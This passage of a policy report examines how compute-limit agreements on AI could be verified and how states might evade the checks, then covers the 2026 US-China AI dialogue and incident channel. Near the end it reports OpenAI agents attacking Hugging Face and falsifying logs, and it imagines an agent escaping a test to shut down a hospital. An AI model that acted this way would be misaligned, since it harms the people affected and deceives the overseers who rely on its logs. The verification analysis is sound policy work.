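| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Disguising data or sending it by another route | Data passing between chips | Analysis unsolved; the strongest versions need new hardware |
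| Sensors and recomputation | Unexplained power use and results that nobody can reproduce | Forging records or padding programs with useless work | Code, data and models | Partly developed |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Using few people and choosing loyal ones | Whatever staff disclose | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Accounts that do not match | Coaching staff to lie | Whatever staff let slip | Could start soon |
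| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Secrecy and counter-intelligence | Anything a spy can reach | States already do it |

### Watching the declared chips

A state could carry out a forbidden training run in a declared data centre and claim that the chips were serving customers. One of the most promising checks in Scher and Thiergart's report needs no access to code. Operators would divide their chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not usefully join a large training run, because the chips in such a run constantly exchange updates. A pod training alone would need about 62 years to reach the cap.

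Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras, using existing technology. But the limits might also block legitimate work with images and video. A state could get around the limits if it found a way to train AI models with much less communication.

If the chips stay connected, inspectors have to account for how they are used. Sensors can measure how much power the chips draw, but this doesn't directly show how much work they do, because different jobs use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of a chip's capacity. Even a small margin of error can be too large when a state has many chips. If a state has a million declared chips and inspectors can account for 99% of their use, the remaining 1% equals the output of 10,000 chips, which is enough to break the cap in 290 days.

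Recomputation tests whether the declared work happened. A developer saves snapshots of its model during training, and inspectors randomly choose segments between neighbouring snapshots and repeat the work in them. If 5% of the segments are false, repeating 60 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a cheater might join the records of several real runs so that only one segment in 1,000 is false, and repeating 60 would then catch it only 6% of the time. Inspectors would need tests that take less computation, so that they could apply them to every segment. They would also have to allow for mismatches in honest records, because the same program can give slightly different results on the same hardware.

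Repeating the work requires the developer's code and model, which may be among a government's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating it on a separate cluster that both states secure. The inspectors would supply and protect the chips, and the host would control everything that left the building, perhaps letting out only a yes or no. The inspectors could then check one thing without seeing the rest, as with the scanner at Votkinsk, but nobody has yet built such a cluster.

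Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips. The traffic on one connection between servers would fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so taps could keep only a sample, and nobody yet knows how to prove from the sample that the chips did only what their owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer design that instead monitors the link between a data centre and the outside world, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The design supplies raw evidence for inspectors to check and does not address undeclared chips.

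Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view of how they are used, since each chip could sign a record of its own work. But the state under inspection has the chips in its own buildings and may have designed them. Such features also have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024. Many hardware flaws are impossible to repair, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart see more short-term promise in sealing each AI chip and a simple monitoring processor in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

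### What staff and spies can find out

Large AI projects involve many people. Published contributor lists name 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so their employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could also use a supervised computer to read the declarations about their own work and point out anything false. Some would notice a lie even if they had never known about the violation.

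If 100 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%, compared with 10% if only ten people know. A secret AI project could restrict knowledge as tightly as the Soviet Vector institute did, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AIs that do this engineering to report violations too, though a state planning to cheat would presumably remove this behaviour first.

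People can reveal information in interviews without meaning to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on which Scher also worked, would use interviews mainly as spot checks. It would also have police run sting operations against people who trade in unregistered chips, and have states monitor smuggling networks. Intelligence agencies can look for such activity without the other state's permission, but an agency may be unable to show other governments its evidence without exposing its sources. Those governments then have to trust the agency's claims without seeing the evidence.

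### Detection has a deadline

If these methods together have a 20% chance each month of exposing a secret project, they have a 74% chance of exposing it within six months (1 − 0.8⁶).

This calculation assumes that the chance of discovery stays the same every month, but a project that has escaped notice for five months is probably well hidden. Suppose instead that half of all secret projects are careless, with a 40% monthly chance of discovery, and the other half are hidden too well to ever be found. The average chance of discovery is still 20% in the first month, but only 48% over six months.

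Discovery may also come too late to help. If the project gives its owner a decisive lead after six months, and the other side needs three months to confirm the violation and respond, the other side must discover it within the first three months. With a 20% chance of discovery each month, the chance of that is 49%.

A cheating state can also use more chips to reach the cap sooner, which gives inspectors less time to find the site. With 10,000 hidden chips, it takes nine and a half months, and a 20% monthly chance of discovery gives inspectors an 88% chance of finding the site in that time. With 100,000 chips, it takes less than one month, so inspectors would need about an 88% chance of finding the site in that month to do as well. A site ten times larger is easier to find, but whether the monthly chance rises that much depends on how well the state hides it.

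### When several layers fail together

If three independent verification layers each catch half of all violations, together they catch 87.5%, because the chance that a violation escapes all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

Shared weaknesses lower this figure. Suppose that in 30% of violations the cheater has a trick that defeats all three layers. For each layer still to catch half of all violations, it must catch about 71% of the remaining violations. Together, the three layers then catch only 68% of all violations. If the layers always succeeded or failed together, the second and third would add nothing, and the figure would be 50%.

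The most obvious weakness that taps and sensors share is that they cannot monitor an undeclared chip if inspectors do not know where it is. Baker and colleagues propose chips and servers that refuse to run forbidden work wherever they are, but millions of existing chips have no such lock. Checks that depend on people fail in different circumstances, so adding a whistleblower programme to technical checks may help more than adding another sensor. The human checks can also protect the technical ones, because a state that wants to tamper with its chips needs engineers, who could report it.

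### False alarms

Suppose a test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant data centres. If one data centre in 200 is breaking the agreement, testing all 200 will flag about ten compliant ones, and the chance that a flagged site is in violation is about 8%. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the site, the chance rises to 62%.

Governments should not treat a single alarm as proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely and ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some of its chips during the investigation. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could settle minor disputes, as commissions have done under arms control treaties.

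Verification takes time, which benefits a guilty state. A state could also break the agreement through many small acts that each have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties for ambiguous cases to discourage this, though these would sometimes penalize an honest state for an accident or a faulty sensor.

### Progress that a cap does not catch

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A hidden site could then train it in the same 290 days with 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, and its cooling equipment would no longer attract attention. The two states could lower the cap, but they would then have to monitor far more sites and bring in more countries.

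Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of such an agreement to fail. Baker and colleagues likewise doubt that limits on computing can hold indefinitely. They think verification should let governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States could gain more time by restricting chip production or large experiments with new training methods, but these restrictions would need verification too.

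A model can also improve after its main training run. Developers train models further in a stage called post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in 2026. They can also let a model use more computing power on each answer or give it better tools. None of these methods requires a training run anywhere near 10²⁶ operations.

The pods show that a check designed for one danger can miss another. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, but at the efficiency assumed earlier, a pod of 128 chips could reach that in about 23 days without communicating with any other pod. Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of the main training run is only a rough measure of danger, and that agreements may eventually have to cover post-training and use. Monitoring every use of a model would require keeping its weights inside closely watched data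 centres, because a single stolen copy could run anywhere.

### How much verification is enough

Scher and Thiergart want verification to make cheating many times harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, but they think weaker checks can still help in combination. They are hopeful that determined governments could verify many agreements even at short notice, because inspectors with physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues put more weight on redundancy and think states cannot be confident in the technical layers of verification until researchers have built them and tried hard to break them. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, argue that a ban on superintelligence could survive quite poor verification because both sides would have so much to fear from racing.

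Part of this disagreement is about technology, but much of it is about which game the states are playing. In the earlier example of two developers, a cheater who is caught in time gets 2 and its victim gets 1.5. Cheating that is not caught in time is worth 3 in the assurance game or 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how confident a state must be in its rival before restraint makes sense.

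| Violations caught in time | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | Never enough |
| 48% | 46% | 74% |
| 74% | 34% | 42% |
| 87.5% | 27% | 30% |

A system that catches about half of all violations is quite useful in the assurance game, where a state can hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same system helps only a state that already trusts its rival a good deal. It is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks the gain from cheating is enormous to demand much better verification than someone who thinks cheating would be nearly as dangerous for the cheater as for everyone else.

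Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify how each government would check that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies. Baker and colleagues suggest making governments responsible for reporting violations on their territory. If a company broke the cap and its government reported the violation promptly, the other side could treat it as the company's alone. If the government stayed silent about a violation it could hardly have missed, the other side would have reason to suspect that the government was involved.

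### What happens after a violation

The numbers in that table are based on the assumption that the victim responds at once by racing. A real government might hesitate, dispute the evidence or decide that good relations matter more, as the United States and Britain did over Soviet biological weapons. All three studies focus on detection and leave most questions about the response unanswered.

Suppose a state gains 10 from a successful violation and loses 20 if the other side catches and punishes it. With a 74% chance of detection and certain punishment, it expects to lose about 12 by cheating, so it complies. If the other side punishes only 30% of the violations it detects, the chance of punishment falls to 22%, and the state expects to gain about 3. In this example, the other side has to punish at least 45% of detected violations to deter cheating. If it punished only 30%, even a 100% chance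 of detection would not be enough.

Baker and colleagues list several possible responses to cheating, including sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks, military strikes and abandoning the agreement. Most would also hurt the state that carried them out, so a cheater may doubt that the other state would follow through. Two states could make the threat more credible by agreeing in advance on what evidence is sufficient, who decides, and which penalties follow automatically.

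Chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence would be one automatic penalty. They would shorten the delay between discovering a violation and responding to it, but whoever controlled the licences could also shut down another country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This would protect honest states from abuse, but it could let a cheater's allies block the punishment.

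## The AI talks between the United States and China in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for telling each other about dangerous incidents. They have not agreed to limit AI training, so there is no limit for inspectors to verify.

### How the talks restarted

The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When officials met in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to U.S. export controls on advanced chips sold to China. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being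 a trap".

Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, nevertheless reached one agreement in Peru in November 2024. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could break into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

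### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list appeared in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

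| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **What to call the technology** | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

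The two versions agree on almost everything except the name. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the American version is not limited to systems far more capable than people. The difference could still lead the two governments to disagree later about whether the channel covers an accident with an ordinary system.

A bigger problem is that nobody has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) added that the White House had not named the agencies that would run the channel. It reported that before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state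 groups as risks the governments might communicate about.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He said they had agreed to establish the channel, but by late November there was still no public sign that either government had used it.

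It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken the phrase to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed that people would have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI would not act autonomously in major military actions. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails".

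The Chinese account is more general. The state-run Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The passage does not mention military decisions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

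The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons concerns only a single decision, but it is firmer than the Shenzhen understanding because both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, but outsiders know of it only from the American side. Xi may well have agreed to exactly what Bessent described. Still, because China never published a promise, it could later act differently and deny having broken one.

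Bessent's own wording also contains two different rules. Requiring a person in "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing a target or a system with only seconds to shoot down a missile. Banning autonomy only in "major" actions might allow both to happen without a person. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which actions count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

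Both militaries have reasons to prefer the looser rule. Frudd notes that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends.

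### What each promise would cost

None of the published texts sets a penalty for breaking a promise, so the last column of this table describes only how the other side might respond.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Could the other side see a breach? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the dialogue | Officials' time | Yes, immediately | Complain or end the talks |
| Report serious incidents | Embarrassment and lost secrets | Only if it learned of the incident in another way | Assume the worst about the next incident |
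| Share testing methods (expected by Bessent) | Clues to what the latest models can do | It sees what it receives, but not what is missing | Share less in return |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | Probably little in peacetime | Hardly at all | Automate its own forces |
| Involve humans in military decisions | Slower action, perhaps a serious handicap in war | Perhaps not even during a war | Remove its own limits |

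The promise to meet is the easiest to check and also the easiest to keep, since a government that planned to race as fast as possible could still send officials to every meeting. The promise about military decisions might demand real sacrifice, but the other side would have great difficulty checking it, because an officer who approves a machine's every suggestion within a second looks much like one who thinks about each.

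Reporting incidents comes closest to a useful test. A government gives something up when it reports one, and some failures to report would come to light, because the victim of a cyberattack may trace it or a company's employees may talk.

### Accidents and attacks

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The two can look the same to the victim. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, China would see only an attack from American computers.

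Suppose the victim initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It believes that the other government would report 80% of accidents and falsely claim an accident after 20% of attacks. If it receives a report of an accident, the chance of an attack falls from 50% to 20%. If it hears nothing, the chance rises to 80%.

This works much less well if governments don't know what their own companies' systems are doing. If the government hears about only half of all accidents in time, it can report only 40% of them. A message then lowers the chance of an attack to 33%, and silence raises it to just 57%. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Even that might not be enough, because a company may itself be slow to find out. VOA cites a Reuters report that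 the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their actions.

The content of a message also matters. A government that had caused an accident would want to help the victim stop the agent, and could send technical details for doing so. An attacker would be less likely to send them, because it would want its attack to succeed. If 80% of governments that had caused an accident would send such details, but only 5% of attackers would, receiving them would lower the chance that the incident was an attack to about 6%.

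The two governments would also have to decide when to use the channel. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give officials more practice and more chances to show honesty. It would also reveal more about what each country's systems can do, which could make a close race more tempting.

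In 1998, the United States and China set up a consultation mechanism for safety at sea. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2009) judged it inadequate after a confrontation over an American surveillance ship, and recommended an agreement like the American–Soviet one of 1972 on incidents at sea. Fortune (2023) reported that China blamed American sanctions for its refusal to restart military communications. Another weakness of such channels, therefore, is that a government may stop answering during a dispute, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

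Even a channel that worked perfectly would not limit AI development, because a country could report every accident promptly and still train the most dangerous systems it could build.

### What each side says about the other

Neither government has offered to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). This is Trump's account of China's view, but Xi did not publicly contradict it. Xi has called for human control of AI, which a government can support without accepting any limit on how fast it develops the technology.

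After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that the country led by a year or more and that others wanted to stop its progress because of that lead. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he also said he was "not looking to open it up". In November he repeated his view that whoever wins the race wins. A leader who believes this will see any pause as a chance for China to catch up, even though a lead of that size should also allow the United States to take some precautions without falling behind.

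Trump's later remarks were a little warmer. Frudd quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the price of "trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen he also said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation". These positions are compatible if he means national rules that the two governments discuss with each other. But Chinese officials would have to guess how much economic value he would give up for safety.

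Xi has described the relationship in friendlier terms. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports his view that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". In Financial Express' *US-China talks*, he compares competition to a race without winners and losers, in which each side tries to catch up with the other. This attitude obviously serves China's interests, because the country that is behind gains more from openness.

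The two governments reacted similarly to Amodei and others who called for slower development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. China's leadership and the media it backs called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. If each government expects the other's calls for restraint to be a trick, such calls are unlikely to build trust.

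In the spring of 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If the accusation is true, the United States gains less by racing than it hopes, because its rival soon gets much of what it builds. But American companies would have good reason to hide their work, which would make it harder for China to see whether they were holding back.

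### Chips as defence and as attack

Bessent argues that the best defence against Chinese models, which he says others use in cyberattacks, is for American companies to stay ahead. Limiting China's access to chips serves the same purpose. In the American view, these limits deny a possible enemy the means to build dangerous AI and give the United States more time to react if China breaks a promise.

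To China, the US chip controls look like an attempt by the country with the strongest AI to keep everyone else weak. The United States continues to build as fast as it can with the same chips, so the controls do not look like shared restraint. They affect hospitals, banks and universities as well as the army.

Both views can be reasonable, as the earlier two-developer example shows. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, each side needed 67% confidence in its rival before it would hold back. Suppose that chip controls raise the American payoff from holding back alone from 0 to 1.5, because China could not race far ahead, and lower China's from 0 to −2, because China would have more trouble recovering. The American threshold falls to 33%, but the Chinese one rises to 80%. The United States would then need less confidence in China to hold back, while China would be less likely to hold back.

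The controls would look more defensive if the United States used the safety they provide to slow its AI development. Trump has ruled out slowing down, so China sees that the controls harm it and sees no American restraint in return.

The dispute continued during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remains the best that China can buy under licence. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s as it tried to develop its own chips.

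Trump accepts that China will make its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) notes. Domestic production could make a later agreement harder to verify, because outsiders would have more trouble counting chips from a closed Chinese supply chain.

### A first step or a cover for racing

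Supporters of the talks think the two countries should practise cooperating before an emergency requires it. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, makes this case. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, also thinks dialogue can build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. He told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

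The talks show some sign of progress in steps. Sullivan called the 2024 nuclear agreement "a breaking of the seal", and two years later the leaders were reportedly discussing all military decisions. But the American side dropped the subject in between, and Mythos revived it. This history is at least as consistent with shared fear bringing the governments together as with one agreement leading to the next.

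Sceptics on each side can point to what the other gains. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the American think tank CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Xi's talk of "strategic stability" appeared aimed at buying time and delaying new tariffs and export controls. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Kratsios has also set a limit on the talks, insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

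Kydd's model explains why meetings can't easily settle these doubts. A government has almost nothing at stake in discussing risks and benefits compared with holding back, so even one that intended to exploit the other would gladly take part.

The channel could even make racing slightly more attractive by making it safer. In the RAND example, a country needed 67% confidence in its rival when racing carried a 15% risk of disaster. If better communication prevented some accidental wars and cut the risk to 10%, the country would need to be certain of its rival. Preventing accidental wars would be a large benefit in itself, so the possibility of a faster race is a poor reason to do without the channel.

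Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree on what counts as an incident and name the offices responsible for reporting one, which would require little of either side and make silence easier to interpret. A government would show more about its intentions by reporting a serious accident that the other side had not discovered, because a government that wanted the talks only as cover would have a strong reason to keep the accident secret.
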